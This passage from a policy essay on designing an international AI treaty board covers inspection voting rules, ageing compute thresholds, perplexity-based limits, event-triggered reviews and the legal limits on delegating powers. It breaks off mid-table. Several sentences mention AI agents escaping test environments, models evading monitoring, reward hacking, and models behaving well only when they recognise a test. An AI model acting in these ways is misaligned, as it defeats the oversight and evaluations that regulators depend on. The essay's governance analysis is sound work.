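The suspension condemned Syria publicly but put little pressure on its government. A government that ignores an organisation's decisions loses little when it can no longer vote on them, and Bashar al-Assad's government had still not met the demands when it fell in December 2024. The 2018 decision was probably more useful, because it allowed investigators to keep publishing evidence after a great power had shut down the previous inquiry. An AI treaty could give its inspectors the power to name violators from the start, which would avoid a dispute over whether they had it.

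### Approving an inspection or failing to stop it

Most boards act only when enough members vote yes. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, at least 30 of the council's 51 members would have to approve an inspection. The fifteen-member council proposed by MIRI would also have to approve challenge inspections. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, however, an inspection goes ahead unless enough members vote to stop it.

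Suppose the United States asks an AI board of 15 members to inspect a data centre in China, and both countries sit on the board. Of the other 13 members, five support the inspection, three oppose it and five abstain. If the United States and China may vote too, there are six votes for and four against.

| Rule | Votes needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by a majority of those voting | 6 of 10 | Inspection approved |
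| Approval by a majority of all members | 8 of 15 | No inspection |
| Approval in the test-ban treaty's proportion | 9 of 15 | No inspection |
| Approval by two-thirds of all members | 10 of 15 | No inspection |
| Three-quarters of all members to stop it, without the two states concerned | 12 of the 13 who may vote | Inspection goes ahead, with only 3 votes to stop it |

The difference is large even when every member votes. Suppose each of the other 13 is equally likely to support or oppose the inspection, independently of the rest. If approval requires eight votes and the two states concerned can vote, the request has a 50% chance. If they can't vote but approval still requires eight, the chance falls to 29%, because the United States loses its vote. Under the stopping rule, the inspection goes ahead 99.8% of the time, because it only takes two members refusing to vote against it.

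In practice, some members would abstain. Between five and 12 did so in each of the Board's six votes on Iran, and many governments would be just as reluctant to choose between the United States and China. Their abstentions would prevent an approval under a rule that counts all members, but would let the inspectors in under a stopping rule, where an inspection goes ahead unless enough members vote against it. Those governments could then truthfully tell China that they had not voted for the inspection.

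This rule invites abuse, because almost no request would fail. A state could request inspections of a rival's data centres to slow the rival's training runs or learn how they work. The Chemical Weapons Convention relies on limited access and a later review to prevent such abuse, but nobody has tested these safeguards. An AI treaty might also cap each state's requests per year and keep the requesting state's nationals off the inspection team. The stopping rule seems the better choice with those limits, because a board can punish a bad request later, whereas evidence could be lost for good while the board seeks enough votes to approve an inspection.

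The OPCW has had the permissive rule since 1997 and nobody has used it, which is a reason not to expect too much from either rule.

### Are AI violations too hidden or too fast for a board?

Uranium leaves particles behind, and the IAEA found them at places in Iran where the work had ended many years before. AI inspectors would lack this advantage. A finished AI model fits on a portable drive, and its owner can send a copy abroad and delete the original in far less than the 108 hours that a state can take to admit chemical weapons inspectors. Training can also finish in weeks, while the IAEA's Board meets about every three months.

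Inspectors often missed the older violations too, so the contrast is weaker than it looks. Wasil and colleagues note that an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002, and that defectors exposed the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme, which no inspectors were looking for. Insiders could reveal a secret training run in the same way, and a treaty could protect and reward them. The largest runs also need thousands of advanced chips and a lot of electricity, which are much harder to hide than the resulting model. But this will help less with detection as better methods make smaller runs dangerous.

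Inspectors could make up for the lack of physical traces by requiring records in advance. Chips in declared data centres could produce tamper-resistant logs of their use, with copies stored outside the operator's control. These logs would preserve evidence that someone had trained a model even if the model was later deleted, but they would not cover chips the regulator had never found.

Speed is the more serious objection. At the threefold yearly rate that MIRI's drafters cite, the computation needed for a given level of AI ability would fall by about three-quarters in the 15 months the Board took to report Iran. The Board met several times during those months and chose to wait, so more frequent meetings would not have helped much. A treaty could make the first response automatic. If a government refused inspectors access, the training run would have to stop at once and stay stopped until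 they got in or the board voted to let it resume.

An automatic pause could be expensive for a developer that had done nothing wrong, so the board would need to hear an appeal within days. But the pause would not require proof of what was happening inside the building. Inspectors know within hours that a guard has turned them away, whereas a hidden violation may take years to establish, as the uranium traces in Iran did.

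## How would a board review the progress of AI?

An AI treaty with outdated limits would not work, even if everyone complied. Developers might use better methods to build the models that the treaty was meant to prevent while staying within its limits, and inspectors would find no violations.

Keeping a limit up to date involves three tasks. Engineers and scientists have to find out what models can do and how much computation it takes to train them. The parties have to assess the treaty, including whether governments comply and whether inspectors get enough access. Then a body with the authority to change the rules has to decide whether to do so. Treaties often give all three tasks to one large meeting, although they suit different bodies. An engineer may be able to measure a new training method in weeks, but has no mandate to close down a company's main business.

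### Reviews that end without a decision

The parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) hold a review conference every five years and adopt its conclusions by consensus. In 2015 the United States, Britain and Canada rejected the draft conclusions because of a plan for a conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia blocked that year's draft over passages on the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine, which Russian forces occupied. When the parties met again in April 2026, the last recommendations they had agreed on were from 2010.

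These failures did limited damage because every obligation in the NPT stayed in force. The treaty's central rule, that no more states may acquire nuclear weapons, means much the same now as it did in 1968. But a compute threshold weakens whenever training methods improve, so a deadlocked review has the same effect as a vote to loosen it.

The NPT's parties did make a major decision in 1995, when the treaty required one. Under Article X, a conference had to be held after 25 years to decide, by a majority of the parties, whether the treaty would continue indefinitely or for a fixed period. The parties made it permanent, as part of a package that included disarmament principles and a stronger review process. No later conference has had to decide anything, which may help explain why governments have been so willing to let these conferences fail.

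Scher and colleagues cite the review conferences of the NPT and the Biological Weapons Convention as precedents for MIRI's draft. Instead of amending the Biological Weapons Convention, its parties have added voluntary "confidence-building measures", such as yearly declarations about high-security laboratories. Voluntary measures are a poor precedent for revising a numerical limit that inspectors enforce.

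The Montreal Protocol connects its reviews to decisions much more closely. At least every four years, the parties must assess their limits on ozone-depleting chemicals. Panels of experts on atmospheric science, environmental effects, and technology and economics report to them before each assessment, and the parties can then act on the reports through the adjustment procedure. In 1987 the parties agreed only to halve their use of CFCs, the best-known of these chemicals, by the end of the 1990s. After the first assessment, they decided in 1990 that developed countries would stop producing CFCs by 2000, and after the second they moved the date to 1996.

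Many of the technology panel's experts work in the industries they assess. They know which substitutes are practical, but their employers have a stake in the panel's conclusions. This conflict of interest would be worse on an AI panel, because a handful of companies hold most of the relevant data. An AI panel would also have less time than the ozone panels. The ozone layer changes slowly enough that a four-year-old assessment is still useful, but an assessment of AI that old would have little practical use.

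*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a conference in Geneva at least once a year to review two limits: a ban on models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and a requirement for safeguards above 10²¹ FLOP. Under Article III, the parties accept that dangerous AI will need less computation over time, so a government could hardly argue that they had meant the original figures to last. But the articles on review require the parties only to review and discuss the limits. An international agency would have the power to adjust them, but the parties only promise to negotiate its creation. Until the agency existed, a conference could agree unanimously that a limit was obsolete but would have no stated procedure for replacing it.

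MIRI's two-member draft separates the three tasks better. Its technical body could require tests of any model from a declared training run, to check whether the thresholds need revising. A review conference open to all parties would consider every three years how the agreement was working. The Executive Council makes all amendments and could ignore any that the other parties recommended. Nobody would have to respond to the test results either, though a drafter could require the Council to vote within a month on any change the technical body recommended.

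| Review | Interval | Who assesses the evidence | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT review conference | Five years | The parties | Recommendations, if every party agrees |
| Montreal Protocol assessment | At most four years | Three expert panels | New limits, by a vote of the parties |
| Miotti's conference | At most one year | The parties, later with an agency | Discussion; the future agency adjusts the limits |
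| MIRI's conference | Three years | The parties; the technical body tests models separately | Amendments, only if the Executive Council agrees |

### The bodies that review AI now

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel consists of 40 experts who serve three years in a personal capacity. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. Their main task is to write a yearly report summarising existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel could describe the likely effects of a compute threshold but not tell governments to adopt one. The panel's mandate excludes military AI.

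The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. Governments, companies and researchers use it to compare policies and discuss the panel's work. It cannot adopt rules, but its co-chairs write a summary afterwards.

The International AI Safety Report began after governments met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the group of about 100 experts who write it, with advice from representatives of some 30 countries and several international organisations. The full editions, published in January 2025 and February 2026, cover what general-purpose AI can do, the risks it poses and how well safeguards work, but make no policy recommendations. The experts issued two shorter updates in late 2025 because the field was changing too fast for a yearly report.

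A board could use any of these bodies to assess the technology and keep the decisions itself. Governments may find that division easier to accept, since a scientific finding would not oblige them to do anything until the board voted. Access is the harder problem, because all three bodies rely mainly on published research and what developers choose to disclose, and the most capable models are often unreleased.

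Access to a company's internal information can change a reviewer's estimate of AI progress. Anthropic let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, study its internal data and interview its staff. METR concluded that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, as thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Counting recent internal models raised one estimate of the speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

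Anthropic redacted much of METR's report, including its analysis of what might slow progress down. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons for withholding them would apply at least as strongly to a board of 35 governments. A treaty could let a small technical staff see everything and give the board only their conclusions, but members would then be voting based on evidence they couldn't check.

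### How quickly a threshold ages

If training becomes g times as efficient each year, then after t years a fixed threshold of C permits training worth C × gᵗ in today's terms. Scher and colleagues put g at about three. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP three years from now would achieve what takes 27 times as much compute today, or 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

A value of three is close to an estimate that Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group, published in 2024. They found that the computation needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, which makes g about 2.8. Their range, from five to 14 months, corresponds to values of g between 1.8 and 5.3. The price of AI services is a different quantity because it also falls when chips get cheaper or companies accept lower profits, and neither change lets a developer achieve more under a limit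 on FLOP.

The current value of g may be higher. METR's finding does not measure it, because it covers one company and includes gains from using more computation. If efficiency gains had sped up in the same proportion, each year would bring two years of progress at the old rate, and g would be 3², or 9. The table uses that value as a stress test. A treaty that banned research on training methods, as MIRI's would, might lower g.

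| Years without a change | Treaty with this interval | Effective training permitted if g = 3 | If g = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Miotti's draft | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 | MIRI's draft | 27 times | 729 times |
| 4 | Montreal Protocol | 81 times | 6,561 times |
| 5 | NPT | 243 times | 59,049 times |

The figures for MIRI's draft are a worst case, in which nobody changes the threshold between conferences. But the table leaves out the time between a decision and the date it binds states. If a conference met after three years and its decision took another 16 months to take effect, as it could under the rules for shipping, the factor of 27 would grow to about 117.

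A board can rearrange the formula to find how often it must act. If it will tolerate a k-fold increase in effective training, a new limit must take effect every ln k / ln g years. To keep the increase below twofold, the board would need a new limit about every 7.6 months if g is 3, and every 3.8 months if g is 9. Even Miotti's yearly conference would be too slow. The board would probably have to let a smaller technical body change the limit, much as the European Commission can update the EU's compute threshold without a new law.

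Lowering the training threshold may also not be enough. MIRI's draft allows 16 H100 chips outside monitored sites, a cluster meant to be too slow for a banned training run. At half their maximum speed, the chips would need about four years to reach the threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. If the board cut that threshold by a factor of 27 to keep pace with three years of progress, the same cluster could exceed it in 54 days. The board would have to reduce the permitted cluster size as well, and inspectors would then have many more buildings to find.

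Anthropic's recent disclosures suggest that training-compute thresholds are already becoming outdated. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports McCandlish saying that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Anthropic called 10²⁶ FLOP a starting point when it supported SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵. McCandlish expects the lower figure to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he believes its training is unusually efficient.

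*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, discusses a disclosure that "most" models used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The first poster calls this very bad news for agreements that verify compute, since unmonitored chips might soon be enough for dangerous training. Another user replies that the strongest models could have used more, and that the outcome depends on how much computation the more dangerous abilities need. The reply seems the better reading of a limited disclosure. It would still be unwise to set a threshold for several years based on what the largest models use today.

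### What should the board measure?

A large practical advantage of compute is that inspectors can estimate it before a training run begins. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training.

The link between compute and ability has also changed with the technology. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that new laws assumed progress came mainly from larger pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. By then, developers were also getting large gains from "reasoning", in which a finished model spends more computation on each question. Pretraining has since started to improve quickly again, at least at OpenAI. A board that had dropped its limits on pretraining in 2025 would have regretted it a year later, so its reviews should cover what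 the limits measure as well as how high they are set.

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a limit based on what pretraining produces instead of the computation it consumes. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he recommends perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model gives a probability to each possible next token, a token being a word or part of a word. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over N tokens:

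log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Researchers also call this score the pretraining loss, and a lower score means better prediction. OpenAI's scores fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for its recent models. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability on the correct token rose from 37% at 0.99 to 47% at 0.76. An OpenAI model began producing major results in mathematics at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, though he doesn't know what they will be.

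He wants developers to agree on a limit that none of them will cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone would be a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he proposed no first limit or date. At the end of the month, OpenAI repeated the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes using perplexity "alongside other evaluations".

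A limit on perplexity would solve part of the ageing problem. If a new method achieved the same score with a third of the computation, developers could train more capable models without crossing a compute threshold, but a limit on the score would still apply. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, quotes a METR employee, speaking in a personal capacity, as saying that much of the recent acceleration comes from efficiency, which a measure of compute alone would miss.

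Comparing developers would be difficult. OpenAI measured its scores on its own internal code, which nobody else has. Companies also divide text into tokens differently and train on different data, and Microsoft's AI chief objected that their scores are not directly comparable. A regulator could reduce the problem by testing every model on the same secret collection of text and calculating the score per byte instead of per token. But a company close to the limit would want a worse score, and could get one by removing anything that resembled the test from its training data while its model improved at everything else.

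The more basic objection is that perplexity covers only pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own figures in reply and stressed that perplexity does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers train a model by rewarding successful answers and actions. This stage can greatly increase a model's abilities without changing its perplexity. The table shows some of the figures in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many tests, and the last column assumes a limit of 0.88.

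| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score | Under a limit of 0.88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | Permitted |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | Permitted |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | Permitted |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | Forbidden |

The limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was much more capable. Anthropic's figures have the same pattern. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, had almost the same perplexity, but their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.

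Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to pursue a high score by improper means. Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behaviour offer some support. Scores (lower is better) fell from 3.19 for its small Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for the much larger Fable 5.2. But the comparison covers only four models, and Kaplan points out that larger models may do better partly because they more often realise they are being tested.

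Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity does not measure the gains from reasoning, which narrows the disagreement between the two companies. OpenAI would put perplexity at the centre of a shared standard. Kaplan would combine tests of finished models with direct tests of whether they can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up research, and outside auditors working within the companies. He would also have companies wait before using each new frontier model to build its successor.

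Anthropic has begun to publish figures on the pace of research. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that since August 2026 Claude has led 26% of the company's AI research and development and taken some part in more than 90%. The company's monitors blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions by its AI agents. In one week of July, safety work received 6% of the computation used for research and development. A board might learn more from a rapid rise in the 26% than from any single test of a model, because such a rise would suggest that g was about to increase. But Anthropic decides what counts as leading a piece of work, and a regulator would need a definition that every company had to use.

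The best reason for a board to use several measurements is that they become available at different times. Inspectors can check planned compute before a run, perplexity during it, and abilities afterward. A treaty could set a limit on each and require a developer to stop if it crossed any of them. This would be harder to evade than a single limit, but it would also delay some harmless models.

### Reviews that an event triggers

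A board could call for a review of AI's progress between scheduled assessments, as the parties to the Montreal Protocol did for CFC-11 in 2018. That May, scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, which the protocol had banned worldwide since 2010, had been rising for several years. The next full assessment was too far off to help, so in November the parties asked their expert panels for extra reports. Emissions were falling again by 2019.

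An AI treaty could specify in advance which events trigger a review by the board. These might include the theft of a model's weights, an AI agent escaping from a test environment, a jump in a company's research speed, or a small model passing a test that only much larger ones had passed before. Suppose a developer reports on 3 March that a model trained with 4 × 10²³ FLOP has passed such a test. The regulator's engineers would have until 17 March to check the result, and the board would have to vote by 31 March on whether to lower the threshold. Nobody could start a similar run in the meantime. The deadlines matter as much as the trigger, since the IAEA's Board had plenty of evidence about Iran in 2025 and still took 15 months to report it.

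Triggers work only if somebody looks for them and reports them. A company that suspected its model would fail a test might put off running it. One remedy is to set in advance when tests must be run. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that American law require companies to assess risks before each new training run and before using a model internally, and to report serious incidents publicly. An international regulator could receive these assessments and reports too. But the tests may become less reliable. Pachocki expects models to get better at recognising evaluations, and a model that behaves well because it recognises a test will not set off any trigger.

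### Limits and permissions that expire

Expiry dates force a board to decide, as the NPT's parties had to in 1995, but the result of a deadlock depends on what expires. The UN Security Council had to renew its panel of experts on North Korea every year. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal, and the panel closed a month later. The sanctions remained, but the UN lost the experts who reported on violations. If an AI board's inspectors or compute threshold needed regular renewal, a minority could remove them by blocking the renewal.

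Permissions would be safer if they expired. A licence for a large training run might last six months, after which the developer would need a new one based on current evidence. If the board couldn't agree, the stricter rule would then stay in place. Developers would be worse off, and some would lose a valuable project because governments were arguing about something else.

The threshold could also fall automatically. If g is 3, cutting the threshold by about 9% a month would keep the effective limit constant. Suppose a change needs ten votes on a 15-member board, and only nine members want a lower threshold. If every cut requires a vote, the threshold stays where it is and grows weaker, but under an automatic schedule it keeps falling unless ten members vote to stop it.

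The accuracy of a schedule depends on its estimate of g. After three years, a threshold that fell threefold a year would be about 3.4 times too strict if the true value were 2, and 27 times too loose if it were 9. The board would still need a yearly assessment to correct the rate, but a missed meeting would do much less harm than it would with a fixed threshold.

The schedule would also need a way to stop. A threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP that fell threefold each year would drop to 10²² in a little over four years, and would eventually cover ordinary scientific computing. Miotti's draft would allow the agency to lift the ban if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. OpenAI would move to the next limit once developers had met a milestone in monitoring. Both conditions put the burden of proof on those who want to go further, but neither text specifies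 how much evidence would be enough. A board should settle that before it has to rule on a finished model in which a company has invested heavily.

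## May a board transfer its powers to another organ by majority vote?

A majority of the board can usually authorise a technical committee to set compute thresholds, if the treaty allows delegation and the board keeps control. The board would probably want to do this if it needed a new threshold every few months. It is less certain how much the board can delegate, because no general rule of international law settles the question. The most detailed case law comes from the EU's courts, whose rulings do not bind organisations outside the EU.

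### Staff, existing organs and new organs

Suppose a treaty lets a board license large training runs. The board could tell the director-general to sign licences for developers that meet the board's conditions. It could let the inspectorate, which the treaty created, decide which developers should get a licence. Or it could create a licensing committee that the treaty does not mention.

A licence that staff sign for the board is still the board's decision. An EU court held in *Lisrestal and others v Commission* (1994) that authority to sign is a matter of internal organisation. Officials may take "clearly defined measures of management or administration" in the name of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and under its control. Another EU ruling, reproduced by the legal research service Lexploria, excludes decisions of principle, because the commissioners must deliberate on them and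 take responsibility for them together. By analogy, an AI board's staff could check an application against a list of safeguards, but the board would have to decide what belonged on the list. The Commission relied on its own rules of procedure to let officials sign, so a treaty would rarely need an express clause allowing it.

When a board delegates a power, the delegate makes the decision. A board can delegate only powers it holds. *Some Preliminary Remarks on the Conferral by States of Powers* (Sarooshi, 2003) applies the same principle to states, which can give an organisation only powers they possess. If an AI board could license training but had no authority over finished models, it could not let the inspectorate order a government to delete a model.

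The board would also have to delegate explicitly. Pelkmans and Simoncini, summarising EU law, write that a delegation needs an explicit decision but not necessarily an explicit treaty clause. An inspectorate could not claim the licensing power just because the board had followed its advice for years.

Article 22 of the UN Charter lets the General Assembly establish the subsidiary organs it considers necessary, but a new organ might not have the same power. In 1973, United Nations lawyers advised that the Commission on Narcotic Drugs needed authorisation from its parent council to set up a sub-commission.

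| | Staff act for the board | An existing organ receives a board power | The board creates a new organ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the treaty allow it expressly? | Rarely | An express clause is safest, but an explicit board decision may be enough | An express clause is safest, but an implied power may be enough |
| Can it cover a power the board lacks? | No | No | Not by delegation, but sometimes under a separate power to create the organ |
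| Who makes the decision? | The board, through its staff | The existing organ | The new organ |

### A tribunal that could bind its creator

In 1953 the UN General Assembly needed $179,420 to pay eleven awards that the UN Administrative Tribunal had made to staff. The Assembly had created the tribunal four years earlier, and some governments thought it could refuse to pay. They argued that a subordinate body cannot bind its creator, and that the Assembly could not give away its control of the budget, on which the Charter requires a two-thirds vote.

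In *Effect of Awards of Compensation Made by the United Nations Administrative Tribunal* (1954), the International Court of Justice held by nine votes to three that the UN General Assembly could not refuse to pay compensation awarded by the staff tribunal it had created. The UN Charter does not mention a staff tribunal, but the Court found an implied power to create one, partly because the UN's immunity kept its employees out of national courts. The Assembly could have made the tribunal's judgments advisory, but it had made them final, so it was bound by them.

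The Assembly had no power to judge staff disputes itself, so it had no such power to delegate. The Court answered that the Assembly had used its power to regulate staff relations when it created the tribunal, and "was not delegating the performance of its own functions". A board may therefore be able to create an organ that does something the board cannot do. An AI board with authority to write licensing rules could argue that this authority allows it to set up an independent tribunal for developers' appeals. The argument would be weaker for an organ that gave orders to states, because the UN tribunal dealt only with the organisation and its employees.

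The Court also said that the Assembly kept control through its power to abolish the tribunal or provide for review of future judgments, but that it could not reopen past judgments. The Assembly did add a review procedure in 1955, and it abolished the tribunal at the end of 2009. If an AI board revoked a delegation, the delegate's earlier decisions might likewise still stand, so the terms of the delegation should specify what happens to them.

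### *Meroni* and the limits on discretion

The European Court of Justice took a stricter view of delegation in *Meroni* (1958). The European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU, wanted to control the price of scrap iron. Its executive, the High Authority, made steel companies pay into a fund that evened out the cost of imported scrap. The High Authority had two private-law bodies in Brussels run the scheme and set the rate of contribution (Patrin 2021, *The Court of Justice in the Archives Project*). Two Italian sister companies called Meroni did not pay. When the High Authority ordered them to, they complained that nobody had properly explained how it had calculated the sum.

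The Court annulled the orders. If the High Authority had set the charges itself, it would have had to give reasons, publish data and accept review by the Court. It imposed none of these duties on the Brussels bodies, so it gave them a power with fewer limits than its own. The rule that a body can't delegate powers it doesn't have therefore also covers the conditions attached to a power.

The Court then went further than its Advocate General, an adviser to the judges who was mainly concerned that companies keep their legal protection. It held that the High Authority could delegate only "clearly defined executive powers", which a court can review against objective criteria, and not "a wide margin of discretion" that would let the delegate make economic policy. The judges reasoned that the treaty's balance of powers among its institutions protected the companies subject to it. Patrin studied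 the case files and found that the judges raised this point on their own initiative.

Suppose an AI board tells a committee to cut the compute threshold in proportion to gains in training efficiency. If training has become twice as efficient, the committee must halve the threshold, and a court can check the measurement. The committee's power here looks executive. A committee told to choose "a safe threshold" would be deciding how much risk the world should accept, which is policy. Most real mandates would fall in between, because even measuring efficiency involves choosing which models and tests to compare.

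A right of veto may not be enough to make a vague mandate lawful. The High Authority lost the Meroni case even though, as Simoncini (2025) points out in *Eroding Meroni*, it had an observer with a veto on the board of the Brussels bodies.

### How the EU relaxed the rule

In 2012, after the financial crisis, the EU gave the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) emergency power to ban or impose conditions on short selling, in which investors sell borrowed shares and hope to buy them back for less. ESMA's measures would override those of national regulators. Britain had tried and failed to block the law, according to Compliance Week, so it challenged it in court.

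*Assessment ECJ Case C 270 12 and relevance for the SRM* (Giegold, 2014) sets out Britain's four grounds of challenge. One was that ESMA's power exceeded the limits set in *Meroni*. Another, based on the 1981 *Romano* ruling, was that ESMA could not adopt general measures with the force of law.

Britain lost on every ground. In *Judgment in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union stressed that conditions and criteria limited ESMA's discretion. According to passages quoted by Out-Law, ESMA could take only two kinds of measure, and it had to consider whether a measure would significantly reduce the threat and whether it would harm the efficiency of markets. The Court also distinguished ESMA from the Brussels bodies because the EU legislature had created ESMA, as European Law Blog's *The legal limits to 'agencification' in the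 EU* (2014) notes, and because the EU treaties now expressly let courts review what agencies do.

EU agencies can therefore use some judgement, although the Court did not fully explain how much. *The European Court of Justice selling us short?* calls the ruling disappointingly brief. The ruling is also an imperfect precedent for an AI board, because ESMA got its power from legislation, whereas the High Authority had delegated by its own decision. A committee whose powers were written into an AI treaty would resemble ESMA more closely than one the board created by vote.

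A later case arose from a June 2017 decision by the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency for failing banks, to transfer Spain's Banco Popular to Banco Santander for one euro. The European Commission approved the decision less than an hour later. Shareholders and creditors argued that the agency held the real power and the Commission had merely rubber-stamped its choice.

In 2024 the Court of Justice held that the technical and discretionary parts of such a plan were "inextricably linked". It treated the agency's plan as preparation for the Commission's decision, so investors could not challenge the plan separately. Simoncini sees two models of accountability in these cases. ESMA can act alone within set criteria, while the bank agency needs the Commission to endorse its assessments. An AI board could use either model for its threshold. Requiring the board's endorsement would be legally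 safer under *Meroni*, but if the board approved new figures within an hour, it would be responsible for calculations it had barely read.

### Keeping control of a delegated power in Kosovo

*Behrami*, a 2007 decision of the European Court of Human Rights (reproduced on lagen.nu), concerned a delegation outside the EU. In June 1999 the UN Security Council authorised a NATO-led force in Kosovo and a UN civil administration. Two sets of applicants later brought complaints against France and Norway, which had troops in the force. One case was about the explosion of an uncleared cluster bomb, and the other about a man the force had detained. The Court had to decide whether the UN or the individual states were responsible for these events.

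The Court asked whether the Security Council had kept "ultimate authority and control" over the force, and found that it had. The Charter allowed the Council to delegate this kind of power to states and other organisations. The Council had done so explicitly and in advance, its resolution defined the force's tasks precisely enough, and the force's leaders had to report back. The Court therefore attributed the detention to the UN. It also attributed the failure to clear the bombs to the UN, because the civil administration was a UN subsidiary organ. Both complaints failed because the UN is not a party to the European Convention on Human Rights.

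The judges cited *Meroni* among their authorities, which suggests that its reasoning has some influence outside the EU. But they wrote that it was not their role to define the Charter's meaning authoritatively. They were deciding who was responsible for an act, and a court deciding whether a delegation was valid might require more.

The Court treated revocation generously. The resolution set up the mission for twelve months, "to continue thereafter unless the Security Council decides otherwise". From the second year on, a single permanent member could have kept the mission going by vetoing a decision to end it, even if the other 14 members wanted to stop. The Court acknowledged this but did not think it enough, by itself, to show that the Council had lost control. An AI board with vetoes would be unwise to copy the resolution's wording.

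### The terms of a model delegation

Suppose a 15-member AI board wants a committee of seven engineers to keep the compute threshold up to date. Its resolution could include these terms.

| Term | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Power given | Change the threshold above which a training run needs a licence | Stops the committee from claiming related powers |
| Limits | Stay between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, follow a published formula and exempt no named company | Gives a tribunal criteria to apply |
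| Reasons | Publish the calculation and as much of the data as secrecy allows | Keeps the duties that would apply to the board |
| Reporting | Notify the board of each change within seven days and report fully every three months | Lets the board notice mistakes |
| Duration | Twelve months, unless the board renews it | Makes the board reconsider |
| Appeal | Any party may appeal within 30 days, but the new threshold applies meanwhile | Protects states without suspending the limit |
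| Revocation | Eight of the 15 members may end the delegation at any time | Keeps control with the board |
| Earlier decisions | The last threshold stands until the board replaces it | Avoids a gap in the rules |
| Further delegation | None without the board's consent | Keeps the decision with the body the board chose |

The formula matters more than the range because a tribunal can check whether the committee applied it correctly. A committee free to choose any figure between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP could vary the permitted computation tenfold, and might do so for reasons that no tribunal could test. With a formula, a state could appeal by arguing that the engineers had found a twofold gain in efficiency when the data showed only a 1.5-fold gain.

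Some powers should stay with the board. The treaty itself should list them, because a majority could rewrite a list that appeared only in a board resolution. The list might include:

- finding that a state has broken the agreement, and choosing the penalty;
- approving the budget and each state's contribution;
- appointing or removing the director-general;
- changing the voting rules;
- lifting a ban altogether.

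These decisions determine who holds power in the organisation or what happens to a particular government, and none follows from a formula. Challenge inspections are harder to classify because they are urgent, but choosing which government to inspect takes much political judgement. A stopping rule like the one for chemical weapons inspections would let a chief inspector act alone unless the board objected within hours.

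### How many votes it takes to grant and revoke

Suppose the board decides by a majority of members present and voting, with a quorum of ten. If all 15 members vote, eight can create the committee and give it power over the threshold. If only ten attend, six are enough, which is 40% of the board. If the seven-member committee also decides by majority, four engineers can then change the threshold for every party.

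Revocation may need more votes than the original grant. Suppose six members of a 15-member board grant the power at a meeting of ten, on terms that require ten votes to revoke it. If all 15 attend the next meeting and the other nine vote to revoke, they fall one vote short. In general, if a board has n members and revocation needs r votes, n − r + 1 members can prevent it, which is six in this example.

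If each of the 15 members is equally likely to support or oppose the committee, the board grants the power 50% of the time. If the members then vote at random again on revocation, they reach the ten votes needed to revoke it only about 15% of the time. Real governments have more settled views, but the rule would still make the delegation much easier to grant than to revoke.

An expiry date puts the burden on the committee's supporters. If the delegation lapses each year unless the board renews it, they need eight votes to keep it when every member votes. In the table, every majority is a majority of the whole board, and the last column shows what happens if seven members want to keep the delegation, five want to end it and three abstain.

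| Rule | Fewest members who can keep the delegation alive | Result |
|---|---|---|
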